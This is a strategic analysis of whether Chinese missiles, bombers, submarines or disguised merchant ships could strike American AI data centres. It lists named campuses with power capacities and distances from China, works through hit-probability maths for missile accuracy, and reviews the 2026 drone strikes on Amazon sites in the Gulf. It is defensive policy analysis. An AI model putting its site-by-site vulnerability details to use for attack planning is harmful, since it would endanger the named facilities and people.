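In late December 2025, photographs from Shanghai showed a small cargo ship, the *Zhong Da 79*, with its deck covered in missile launchers built into shipping containers. TWZ's *Chinese cargo ship packed full of modular missile launchers emerges* counts 60 large launch cells, two thirds as many as on an early American Arleigh Burke destroyer. The containers stood five across and three deep, with four tubes in each. The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship* quotes the analyst Rick Joe's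 estimate of 48 to 60. The ship also had a large radar and a short-range defensive gun, and its extra life rafts suggest a larger crew than usual.

Markings on the containers identified them as a "development kit" for a containerised weapon module, according to Sutton's *Chinese Q Ship*. A Q-ship is a warship disguised as a merchant vessel. Sutton calls the *Zhong Da 79* a demonstration ship. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese container ship gets mobile launch track for drone fighters* reports that within weeks a truck-mounted catapult for combat drones had replaced most of the ship's launch cells. A navy preparing the ship for a mission would be unlikely to rebuild it so soon, so the *Zhong Da 79* looks much more like a test bed.

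The launchers' purpose is also unclear, and Naval News describes the missile types as largely a mystery. The cells look large enough for the CJ-10, the YJ-18 or the YJ-21 anti-ship ballistic missile, but no one can tell from the photographs whether any missiles were inside. According to TWZ, the big radar suggests an air defence role, with the ship stationed forward to protect other vessels. Asia Times interprets the project as a test of whether merchant ships with concealed weapons could fire surprise salvos in a war over Taiwan or with the United States.

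The US Navy has shown that the basic technology works by firing an SM-6 missile from a containerised launcher on one of its own warships. American analysts worry about launchers hidden on merchant ships because these ships cross the Pacific every day and nobody treats them as warships. A merchant ship with a hidden launcher would also avoid several of the difficulties a submarine faces, including the need to stay quiet.

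The *Zhong Da 79* is weak evidence that China can fire cruise missiles from disguised merchant ships on the far side of the Pacific. It is a 97-metre coastal vessel, and its radar and gun were in plain view, so it was not usefully disguised. A disguised ship would have to do without them, leaving it almost defenceless once it fired. It would also need a trained missile crew, secure communications and accurate target data. Preparing several such ships would involve shipyards, ports and many people, any of whom might give the plan away. The United States would have strong reasons to search Chinese shipping in a crisis, and China could not count on its merchant ships moving freely once fighting began.

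Attacking from a ship disguised as an ordinary freighter would also break international law. Under a Hague Convention of 1907, a merchant ship becomes a lawful warship only if its state commands it directly, it carries the outward marks of a warship, and it has a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. The state must also announce the conversion as soon as possible. A ship that met these conditions would lose its disguise. China might accept breaking the law in a desperate war, but the United States and its allies would then have reason to treat any Chinese merchant ship as a possible attacker, and China depends heavily on trade by sea.

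### Why submarine-launched ballistic missiles do not fill the gap

China's ballistic missile submarines carry the JL-3, which can reach parts of the contiguous 48 states from waters near China. But the JL-3 is a nuclear weapon, and neither Brookes nor the Department of War describes a conventional version.

China could in theory build a conventional missile for its missile submarines, but the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Each one would replace a nuclear missile in one of the submarines' 72 tubes. The submarines are meant to survive a nuclear attack and strike back, so they need to stay hidden. Firing a conventional missile would reveal the submarine's position and put its remaining nuclear missiles at risk. The launch could also be mistaken for a nuclear one, the fear that led Congress to cancel the conventional Trident.

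Newer submarines are unlikely to change this. Brookes expects the next class, the Type 096, to carry a longer-range missile, the JL-4, that can reach large parts of the United States from protected waters. He presents the missile as an improvement to China's nuclear deterrent. In October 2026, Chinese state media said that the country's nuclear submarines had reached their third generation and had carried out that July's test launch into the Pacific. Analysts had thought the launch came from an older Type 094. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) reports that *Xinhua*, the official news agency, called the weapon a "strategic missile". In Chinese military usage, that term normally means a nuclear missile.

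## Which American AI sites lie within reach

Based on published ranges, no conventional weapon in Chinese service can reach the AI data centres of Texas, Virginia, Tennessee or Louisiana from Chinese soil. The five largest American AI sites are all at least 9,000 km from China. The Pacific Northwest, which has a small share of known American AI computing, is within the DF-27's maximum range of 8,000 km, but only if the missile is launched from China's far northeast.

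Most of the big sites are between 8,800 and 10,000 km from China's northern tip, so a missile that flew 20% farther than the DF-27 could reach many that are now out of range.

### How researchers count AI sites

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public list of large AI data centres. It estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. Buildings count as one site if they are close together, share an owner or operator, and contain AI chips. In late November 2026 the list had 99 sites worldwide, with more in the United States than in any other country.

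The usual measure of a site's size is IT power, the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs. The 99 sites together have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

The figures for individual sites are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 or 1,300. Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more IT power than the campus at Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less computing capacity, because the two use different chips.

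The ranking of sites by power changes from month to month. On 6 November New Carlisle was the largest site, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis was second, at 946 MW. By 23 November the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The list also leaves out much of the world's AI computing. In September, when it had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44%. It concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have roughly 100 MW or more when complete, so it covers the giant campuses well but is a poor guide to AI chips in smaller or older buildings.

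### Where the largest campuses are

Five American sites, none of them west of Texas, account for more than a quarter of the IT power on the list: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (636 MW).

Memphis has the largest concentration of AI computing in one city. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 1,531 MW in early 2027. The older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, has 340 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of its computing capacity. Farther south, Amazon has two sites in central Mississippi, with 284 and 228 MW according to *Map & projects*, a web page that republished Epoch AI's estimates in about June 2026.

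Texas has 15 sites on the list, more than any other state. The best known is Abilene, the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the whole campus at 824 MW, assuming that the last two buildings opened around the start of November.

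Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second campus in the next county that had no power online in July and should eventually have 1,400 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five other Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Such plans can change. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project.

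In the Midwest, Anthropic and Amazon share the New Carlisle campus. Ohio has seven sites on the list, including Prometheus and two Google sites of 339 and 303 MW. Google also has several sites of 140 to 240 MW in Nebraska and Iowa. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had 369 MW around June, but its planned capacity of 2,263 MW by 2028 is the largest of any site Epoch AI tracks.

Meta is building an AI site, Hyperion, in northeast Louisiana. It is not yet operating, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that it will have 1,632 MW at the start of 2028. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, though there is no concrete evidence so far that it will have that much at this one location.

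Arizona's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* puts the largest, in a Phoenix suburb, at 202 MW. Epoch AI's *Stream Phoenix* describes a second site in the same suburb, with 64 MW now and 220 MW projected for 2030.

The Pacific Northwest has one large AI site on the list, Google's campus at The Dalles, Oregon. Epoch AI's *Google The Dalles* puts it at 154 MW. Just beyond the region, Meta has 152 MW at Kuna, Idaho, and Google has 161 MW in Storey County, Nevada. No site in Washington State or California was among the 30 largest as of about June.

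### Training campuses and ordinary cloud sites

Most data centres have little to do with training AI. Ordinary cloud sites rent out computing for websites, storage and business software. The two most famous American clusters of data centres, in northern Virginia and eastern Oregon, consist mainly of cloud sites.

Outsiders can seldom be sure what a given building does, because companies rarely announce where they trained a model. Goodyear is an exception, since Microsoft indicated in May 2026 that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 there. Elsewhere the evidence is indirect. A campus is probably built for training if it has hundreds of thousands of AI chips and serves one developer, as Abilene and Colossus 1 do. Epoch AI notes that more computing at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. But even the largest campus can run many jobs at once, and answering users' requests may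 take up much of its time.

Northern Virginia is the clearest case of a cloud region. *Beyond Loudoun* (Janney, 2026) counts 200 data centres operating in Loudoun County at the end of 2025, with 117 more in the pipeline. *Virginia*, by the market data firm DC Byte, calls the state the largest data centre market in the world and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as major presences. It puts the state's supply at 37,876 MW, but this includes projects still at an early stage, and most of the buildings are for general use. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the combined IT power of the sites on the AI list, which is less than half as large.

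At least three of the seven Virginia sites on the AI list are around Richmond, well south of Loudoun County. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* and *QTS Richmond 2* list two of them at 238 and 180 MW but do not identify the chips' owner. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists a third at 82 MW and describes OpenAI's use of it as speculative. Together the three have 500 MW, less than half as much as New Carlisle. Axios' *Mapped* (2026) reports two new data centres planned for Chesterfield County, near Richmond, and a Google project there about twice their combined size.

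Eastern Oregon looks similar. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, counts 14 large data centres in the Lower Umatilla Basin, with Amazon among the operators. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes its community spending in the area's two counties, Morrow and Umatilla. *Data centers in Oregon*, by the commercial tracker Cleanview, ranks the state's ten largest campuses by operating capacity, seven of which belong to Amazon.

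In central Washington, Microsoft has data centres at Quincy and is developing more at Malaga and East Wenatchee. According to Cleanview's *Data centers in Washington*, one of the Quincy campuses is the only campus in the state with 200 MW or more.

These cloud campuses could weaken the claim that the Northwest has little AI computing. Cleanview puts each of Amazon's seven Oregon campuses at 200 MW or more, for a total of at least 1,400 MW. There is no public data on how much of that runs AI chips, but a fifth would be 280 MW, nearly twice the figure for The Dalles.

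### How far each region is from China

The table gives great-circle distances from China's northern tip to a city or county in each region, rounded to the nearest 100 km. The northern tip is the closest Chinese territory to the Midwest, Virginia and the South. Capacities are IT power, and those for the smaller sites date from mid-2026.

The last column assumes a submarine just off the American coast with a cruise missile that can fly 2,000 km, the upper estimate for a naval version. "Pacific" means the site is within 2,000 km of the American Pacific coast. "Atlantic or Gulf" means the submarine would have to be off the Atlantic coast or in the Gulf of Mexico.

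| Region | Main sites (MW) | Distance (km) | Inside DF-27's 8,000 km? | Inside 9,600 km (20% more)? | Inside H-6's 5,500 km? | Cruise missile from offshore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Washington | Microsoft cloud campuses | 7,300 | Yes | Yes | No | Pacific |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Google (154) | 7,400 | Yes | Yes | No | Pacific |
| Eastern Oregon | Amazon cloud campuses | 7,500 | Yes | Yes | No | Pacific |
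| Southwestern Idaho | Meta Kuna (152) | 7,800 | Yes | Yes | No | Pacific |
| Storey County, Nevada | Google (161) | 8,100 | Just outside | Yes | No | Pacific |
| San Francisco | No large AI site listed | 8,100 | Just outside | Yes | No | Pacific |
| Eastern Nebraska and western Iowa | Google Papillion (237), Council Bluffs (237), Omaha (158) | 8,800 | No | Yes | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Southeastern Wisconsin | Microsoft Fairwater (369; 2,263 planned) | 8,900 | No | Yes | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
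| Phoenix area, Arizona | Microsoft Goodyear (202) | 9,000 | No | Yes | No | Pacific |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic-Amazon (1,037; 1,925 planned) | 9,000 | No | Yes | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Central Ohio | Meta Prometheus (676), Google New Albany (339), Google Columbus (303) | 9,300 | No | Yes | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stargate (1,750 planned) | 9,400 | No | Yes | No | Pacific |
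| Northern Virginia | Mostly cloud | 9,500 | No | Yes | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Abilene, Texas | Stargate (824) | 9,600 | No | On the line | No | Pacific |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Colossus 2 (1,246), Colossus 1 (340) | 9,700 | No | No | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Richmond, Virginia | QTS 1 (238), QTS 2 (180) | 9,700 | No | No | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Central Mississippi | Amazon Madison (284), Amazon Ridgeland (228) | 9,900 | No | No | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
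| Northeastern Louisiana | Meta Hyperion (1,632 planned) | 9,900 | No | No | No | Atlantic or Gulf |
| Atlanta area, Georgia | Microsoft Fairwater (636) | 10,000 | No | No | No | Atlantic or Gulf |

The H-6 bomber could not reach the 48 contiguous states even from a runway on China's border, because their nearest corner is about 6,800 km away. If Russia let the bomber fly from Anadyr, the sites in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Nevada would be within range, at distances of 4,000 to 5,000 km. Arizona, at about 5,750 km, would still be out of range.

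Every site in the table is within 2,000 km of some coast, so even the inland sites are within range of a submarine off that coast. But to strike most of the large campuses, a Chinese submarine would have to get into the Atlantic or the Gulf.

Abilene is a partial exception because it is about 1,600 km from the American Pacific coast. A missile with a 2,000 km range could reach it if fired from close to shore, but not from 500 km out at sea. A missile with a 1,500 km range would fall short even from close to shore.

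### Why the Northwest is marginal

For a DF-27 launched from China's northern tip, the 8,000 km line runs from northern California through northern Nevada and southern Idaho, then northeast across the plains to North Dakota. The area northwest of the line is large, but most of it has few people and few data centres.

Three of the 30 largest sites on the June list are in or near this area: The Dalles, Kuna and Storey County. Together they have 467 MW, about 6% of the capacity of the American sites among those 30. Their share has probably fallen since then, because Colossus 2 and Abilene have together added more than 1,100 MW.

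For some sites, a small change in launch point determines whether they are within range. Storey County is about 50 km out of range from China's northern tip but about 200 km within range from its eastern tip. The distances for San Francisco are similar. San Francisco might matter to an attacker because several leading AI companies are based there, but the largest computing campuses are elsewhere.

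The Northwest looks even safer when distances are measured from known bases. Jilin City, one of two places in the northeast where the Nuclear Notebook lists a missile brigade, is roughly 8,050 km from The Dalles and 8,100 km from the Umatilla area, both just outside the limit. Quincy would be inside it by about 20 km, which is less than the error in the calculation. Both suspected DF-27 bases are more than 9,000 km from all of these places, so China would have to move launchers closer before it could strike them.

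The DF-27 would also pose little threat if its true range were 6,800 km, 15% below the Pentagon's maximum estimate, because it could then barely reach the 48 contiguous states from anywhere in China.

The Dalles is still a substantial site, with almost the same computing capacity as Goodyear, where Microsoft trained a model of its own. A training run there could matter a great deal to Google, but the company has many other places to put one. Just five of its sites in Ohio, Nebraska and Iowa together have more than eight times as much IT power as The Dalles.

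### If the missiles fly farther than published

A 20% increase in range would take the DF-27 from 8,000 to 9,600 km. Fired from China's northern tip, it could then reach Nebraska, Wisconsin, Arizona, Indiana, Ohio, New Mexico and northern Virginia. Abilene, at a calculated distance of 9,587 km, might or might not be within range, because the spherical formula can be wrong by nearly 50 km at that distance. Memphis would be about 60 km out of range.

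The big sites come into range one after another within a narrow band:

| Increase over 8,000 km | Range (km) | Places newly inside, from the northern tip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,800 | San Francisco; Storey County, Nevada |
| 15% | 9,200 | Eastern Nebraska, Wisconsin, Arizona, New Carlisle |
| 20% | 9,600 | Central Ohio, New Mexico, northern Virginia; Abilene on the line |
| 25% | 10,000 | Memphis, Richmond, Mississippi, Louisiana, Atlanta |

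The finding that China cannot reach Texas or Virginia from its own soil would be wrong if the true range were more than about a fifth above the figure used. The margin for Memphis and Louisiana is only slightly larger.

The current building programme will leave the large campuses at about the same distance from China. The five sites with the largest planned capacity are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. A DF-27 with its published range could reach none of them. With a range of 9,600 km, it could reach the sites in Wisconsin, Indiana and New Mexico, which will have nearly two thirds of the five sites' combined capacity.

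China has extended the range of its missiles by far more than 20% before. The DF-31A, for example, flies more than 50% farther than the original DF-31. Building a conventional missile that reaches Abilene within ten years looks well within China's technical ability.

The missile now in service is less likely to fly that far already. The Department of War gives 8,000 km as its maximum range, and no publicly reported test has come close to that distance. If the published figure is wrong, it seems at least as likely to be too high as to be 20% too low.

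The launch site would still matter with a longer-range missile. A missile with a range of 9,600 km could reach Seattle and The Dalles, but not Kuna, from Changzhi, one of the two suspected DF-27 bases. From Leping, the other base, Seattle would be right at the limit of its range and The Dalles about 250 km beyond it. An attacker would still have to launch from the extreme north to reach Ohio or Virginia.

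A 20% increase in range would not bring the 48 states within reach of China's bombers. If only the H-6's missile improved, from 2,000 to 2,400 km, the total reach would rise from 5,500 to 5,900 km. If the aircraft's radius also grew by 20%, the total would be 6,600 km, about 200 km less than the shortest distance from China to the 48 states.

A submarine off the Pacific coast with a 2,400 km missile could reach the Google sites in Nebraska and western Iowa, about 2,100 km inland. Hyperion in Louisiana would be at the edge of the missile's range. Memphis, about 2,500 km from the Pacific, would be out of range, as would Wisconsin, Indiana, Ohio and Virginia.

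## Whether a conventional warhead could find, hit and disable a data centre

A conventional warhead has to land within tens of metres of most targets to do serious damage, and nobody outside government knows whether the DF-27 missile can do that after flying thousands of kilometres. A data centre is easy to find because it does not move. Disabling one is also possible, since Iranian drones put Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of service for more than six months in 2026. China's main difficulties would be accuracy and the small number of missiles it could spare.

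### The effect of a miss

The textbook formula for the chance that one shot lands close enough is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the radius within which a shot counts as a hit. CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half of all shots land. If R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of a hit is 50%.

The formula assumes that misses follow the same bell curve in every direction. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve, the chance of landing within R of the target is 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²). The CEP is the radius at which this chance is one half, which is about 1.18σ. Writing σ in terms of the CEP gives the formula above.

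For an abstract target with an R of 50 m, a missile with a CEP of 30 m has about an 85% chance of a hit, since (50/30)² is about 2.78. With a CEP of 100 m, (50/100)² is 0.25 and the chance falls to about 16%, so an attacker would need four missiles for an even chance of at least one hit.

A nuclear warhead has a much larger R because it can wreck ordinary buildings a kilometre or more away. The table compares the 50 m target with an R of 1,000 m, a round number chosen for illustration.

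| CEP | Chance of a hit, R = 50 m | Chance of a hit, R = 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 85% | almost 100% |
| 100 m | 16% | almost 100% |
| 200 m | 4% | almost 100% |
| 500 m | under 1% | 94% |

A missile with a circular error probable (CEP) of 200 m is dependable against a data centre with a nuclear warhead but nearly useless with a conventional one.

The right value of R depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Large data centre buildings are more than 100 m long, so R would be more than 50 m if any hit on the building counted. But such a hit may not stop the work inside.

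The formula also leaves out missiles that fail in flight or that defences shoot down. If one missile in five did not arrive, the 85% chance would fall to 68%. The formula assumes the shots centre on the target. An error in the target's coordinates would shift every shot in the same direction, and firing more missiles would not correct it.

### How accurate the DF-27 might be

Accuracy is harder to achieve at long range because small errors early in the flight grow. If a missile's heading is off by a thousandth of a degree when its motors stop, and nothing corrects it later, it will land about 100 m to one side of its target after 8,000 km. A glide vehicle can correct its course on the way down, but only if its navigation system can measure its position precisely at several times the speed of sound.

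The DF-27's anti-ship version is some evidence that the missile is accurate, because hitting a moving ship requires steering in the last part of the flight. The largest American carriers are about 330 m long and less than 80 m wide, so a useful anti-ship missile cannot miss by much. The land-attack version may share some of this technology. But a sensor that picks out a ship against open water might not recognise one building among many, and no public test shows the DF-27 hitting a ship.

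The Department of War calls two other Chinese weapons, the DF-26 and the ballistic missile carried by the H-6N bomber, "highly precise", but gives no CEP for either. It uses the phrase when explaining why they would suit a small nuclear warhead, which needs less accuracy than a conventional one. The miss distance from the DF-27's 2023 flight test has not been made public.

A CEP of 30 m and one of 100 m are therefore both plausible for the DF-27. The missile would be a serious threat to a single building at 30 m but a poor one at 100 m.

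### Two different ranges in the Pentagon's report

The Pentagon's 2025 report seems to contradict itself about how far China can strike. It lists the DF-27, which has a range of 8,000 km, but also says Chinese strikes would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) of the Chinese mainland. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) repeats both figures without reconciling them.

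The 8,000 km figure is the range of one type of missile, while the shorter distance is a judgement about a whole Chinese military operation to stop foreign forces from intervening in a war. It appears in a passage about the PLA's networks for surveillance, communication and command. According to the Department of War, these networks largely determine how far the PLA can reach and how quickly it can complete a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

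Many of the targets in that kind of operation would be ships and aircraft. China would have to find them, track them and get their positions to units from several services quickly enough to fire. A longer-range missile would not solve that problem, and Erickson notes that the Pentagon expects the PLA to have trouble coordinating such strikes and carrying them out in time.

The number of missiles probably matters too. The outer limit of 3,700 km is close to the DF-26's maximum range of 4,000 km, and China has hundreds of DF-26s. Beyond that distance it has only the DF-27 and some bombers. The Pentagon says Chinese strikes could seriously challenge American forces if China can carry them out "in sufficient volume", which would be much harder with so few weapons.

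The report's executive summary says that Chinese strikes "could potentially range up to" the same 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles. Taken literally, this seems to limit how far the missiles fly, which would contradict the table. The summary is probably a loose paraphrase of the longer passage, which is the better guide.

This judgement suggests that China could not keep up a large bombing campaign at a distance of 7,500 km, but it does not mean that a DF-27 would fail against a building that far away. A strike on one fixed site needs only one service and can wait until the crew is ready.

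### Why a building is easier to find than a ship

A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 28 km in half an hour. A missile aimed at the ship's position at launch would miss, so China needs up-to-date information on its location until the moment of firing and preferably during the flight. It would need satellites or aircraft to track the ship, and communications that keep working while the United States tries to jam or destroy them.

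China has invested heavily in radars and surveillance satellites. The Department of War says its radars can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first and second island chains, and that its surveillance satellite fleet more than tripled between 2018 and January 2024. The department's report puts the fleet at more than 359 satellites in one place and, after 67 launches during 2024, at more than 500 in another. These figures do not add up, perhaps because the second covers a wider class of satellites. Either way, the fleet is large enough to photograph any American data centre repeatedly.

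A data centre does not move and the United States could not hide it, so an attacker would not need to track it constantly. The attacker could find its coordinates in peacetime, check them and load them into the missile before launch. The missile would then need an order to fire and a way to navigate, which might include signals from China's own navigation satellites. The United States could jam those signals near the target.

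Two findings about Chinese weaknesses support this distinction. Jones and colleagues conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and checking targets that planners did not choose in advance. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports another of their findings, based on interviews with observers, that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. Both weaknesses would matter much less in a planned attack on a building than in a battle against American carriers.

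China would still need information after the strike to know whether to fire again. Satellites could photograph a damaged roof, but the images might not show whether the computers underneath were still working, and the owner would have good reason to keep that secret.

### Large campuses and few missiles

The biggest AI sites consist of several separate buildings. Abilene, for example, has eight, each with about 100 MW of IT power, so destroying one would remove roughly an eighth of the campus's capacity. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of buildings whether the damage would spread further or whether the owner could have the rest running again within days.

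A missile's conventional warhead usually weighs between a few hundred kilograms and about two tonnes. A warhead of that size can ruin part of a large building and start a fire, but it will not flatten a campus spread over several square kilometres. The DF-27's payload is not public, and it may be near the lighter end of those weights when the missile is fired to its maximum range.

Suppose, for illustration, that China fired 12 DF-27s, each at a separate target with an R of 50 m. It could expect about ten hits with a CEP of 30 m and about two with a CEP of 100 m, assuming that every missile works and none is intercepted. Twelve missiles could be a large part of the force, whose size is not public.

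There is no reliable public price for a DF-27 either, but a rocket that can cross the Pacific costs far more than a drone or a short-range missile, so China could not treat it as expendable.

The PLA would have many other uses for these missiles in a war over Taiwan, such as threatening carriers on their way to the fight, bases in Alaska and Hawaii, or American tanker airfields. Hitting any of these might affect the war within hours or days. Destroying an AI data centre would probably affect it more slowly, unless the American military depended on that site. A Chinese commander with two dozen DF-27s would therefore have little reason to fire many of them at data centres.

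A government might still accept a poor exchange of missiles for buildings if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from one AI training project. It would have to disable enough of the project's computing to cause a useful delay, and the developer might have other sites to move to.

### What drones did to data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence of what conventional weapons do to data centres comes from the 2026 war with Iran. At about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates and caused sparks and fire, according to its status page. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 AWS services were down in the region. Amazon did not at first confirm that the cause was an Iranian attack.

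Two days later the company gave more detail, saying that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also damaged its infrastructure (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). The buildings suffered structural damage, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

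Press accounts differ. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that drones or missiles struck all three facilities, while 404 Media reported missiles in its headline. Amazon, whose account is more precise and probably better, said that drones hit two of the facilities directly and narrowly missed the third. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, so the strikes seem to have been deliberate.

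The outage was severe partly because of where the strikes hit. Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which defeated backup plans designed for the loss of one. Kahn reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region a second time, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Reuters, cited in the same article, called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

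Recovery took much longer than it would after most accidents. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon expected it to be "prolonged". On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, the company announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon designs its services to withstand.

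| | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | Two facilities directly hit, two of three zones out | One facility damaged by a nearby strike |
| Later in March | Recovery continuing | Second disruption |
| 15 September 2026 | Data in one zone unrecoverable | Whole region effectively offline |

The September news was less final than some headlines suggest. Amazon had lost the data and the use of the sites, but it had not announced that it was leaving. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* stresses that there was no recovery timeline, and also reports that the Emirates was considering underground data centres. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months".

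Most customers were interrupted for less time than the sites were down. According to Haranas, most could restart in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. A company training a large AI model could also keep copies of its work elsewhere, but to continue it would need to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips, which is much harder than moving a bank's records to a neighbouring region. The head of an Amazon partner company told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

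These attacks show that a few modest warheads can disable a data centre for months. They are weaker evidence that China could do the same to one in the continental United States. Iran was firing across the Gulf, at most a few hundred kilometres, with cheap drones that it could launch in large numbers. No one has published how many it aimed at these buildings, so the hit rate is unknown. The war also continued around the damaged sites, which may have slowed repairs. A site in Oregon might recover faster, though its owner would still have to replace specialised equipment that other AI companies also want.

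### Purges and faulty equipment in the Rocket Force

The Rocket Force, which would fire the DF-27, has been at the centre of China's military corruption scandal. The Department of War reports that Xi Jinping has fired two of the force's commanders, along with deputy commanders, chiefs of staff and a leading engineer. In 2023 he replaced its leadership with officers from the navy and air force, an unusual step. Erickson notes that the new commander, a navy officer, later lost the job too.

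The trouble extends to the companies that make the weapons. In 2023 investigators focused on purchases of rockets and missiles, then moved on to most of the arms industry. At least 26 current and former managers of state arms suppliers have lost their posts or come under investigation. In March 2024 General He Weidong, one of the PLA's most senior officers, complained to military delegates about poor equipment and false reports. A year later he was reportedly in detention.

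The public examples of faulty equipment, such as the silo lids and the submarine that sank at its pier, do not involve the DF-27. But a force that accepted faulty silo lids may also have accepted defective missile parts. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the likely effects of corruption.

They also describe a military with almost no combat experience. China last fought a major war nearly 50 years ago, against Vietnam, and did relatively badly. Exercises are a poor substitute because many are scripted or too easy. Ma cites a Chinese scholar's complaint that training lacks the "smell of gunpowder", and describes a culture in which one mistake can end an officer's career.

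Some of these weaknesses would matter little in a strike on a data centre. Jones and colleagues think that China's pairing of each commander with a political commissar could slow decisions and discourage initiative in battle. But China's leaders would surely decide for themselves whether to bomb the United States, and the launch crew would only need to follow a prepared plan. Bad parts and false maintenance records are a more direct concern, because they could make the missile fail.

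Even so, reliability would have to be very poor to matter as much as accuracy. If a third of the missiles failed, the 85% chance of a hit in the earlier example would drop to 57%. Increasing the CEP from 30 m to 100 m would instead cut the chance from 85% to 16%. More than four in five missiles would have to fail to lower it that much.

### Whether these problems will last

Several analysts expect the purges to weaken the PLA only temporarily. Erickson writes that Xi's campaign creates "short-term churn" but may produce a more capable force in the longer term. The Department of War also expects some disruption in the near term but thinks the PLA could become more proficient if it removes the conditions that allow corruption. It finds that China is still making steady progress towards its military goals for 2027.

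The Rocket Force has also continued to launch missiles. In August 2022, before the purges, it fired several ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, at least four of which flew over the island. In 2024, after the first dismissals, it carried out its long-range test into the Pacific and later fired several ICBMs in quick succession inside China. These launches are evidence that at least some crews and missiles work. But China chose the time and presumably prepared carefully, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary brigade would perform at short notice.

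*The 'crown jewel' of the Chinese military* (Panella, 2024) warns that the United States cannot afford to bet on all of the Rocket Force's missiles being defective, and quotes Tom Shugart, a former American submariner, on the force's central place in Chinese plans. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) accepts that the PLA has well-documented shortcomings but argues that analysts can give them more weight than the capabilities China has built to overcome them. He is writing about an invasion of Taiwan, which is far more complicated than firing a few missiles at fixed targets, so if inexperience does not rule out the invasion, it is even less likely to rule out the missile strike.

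The problems may persist. The Department of War points out that earlier campaigns failed to end corruption, probably because the Communist Party would not change the practices behind it or let independent bodies investigate. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the new officers are good commanders or merely loyal ones. They looked for weaknesses to balance work that focuses on Chinese strengths, but they also found that China has improved in almost every area.

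American planners would be unwise to rely on Chinese missiles failing. Chinese planners would still have to take possible failure seriously, because a strike on the United States would carry enormous risks even if the missile missed. Doubts about a weapon's parts or accuracy may therefore discourage a small attack more than a large one, which could succeed even if some missiles failed.

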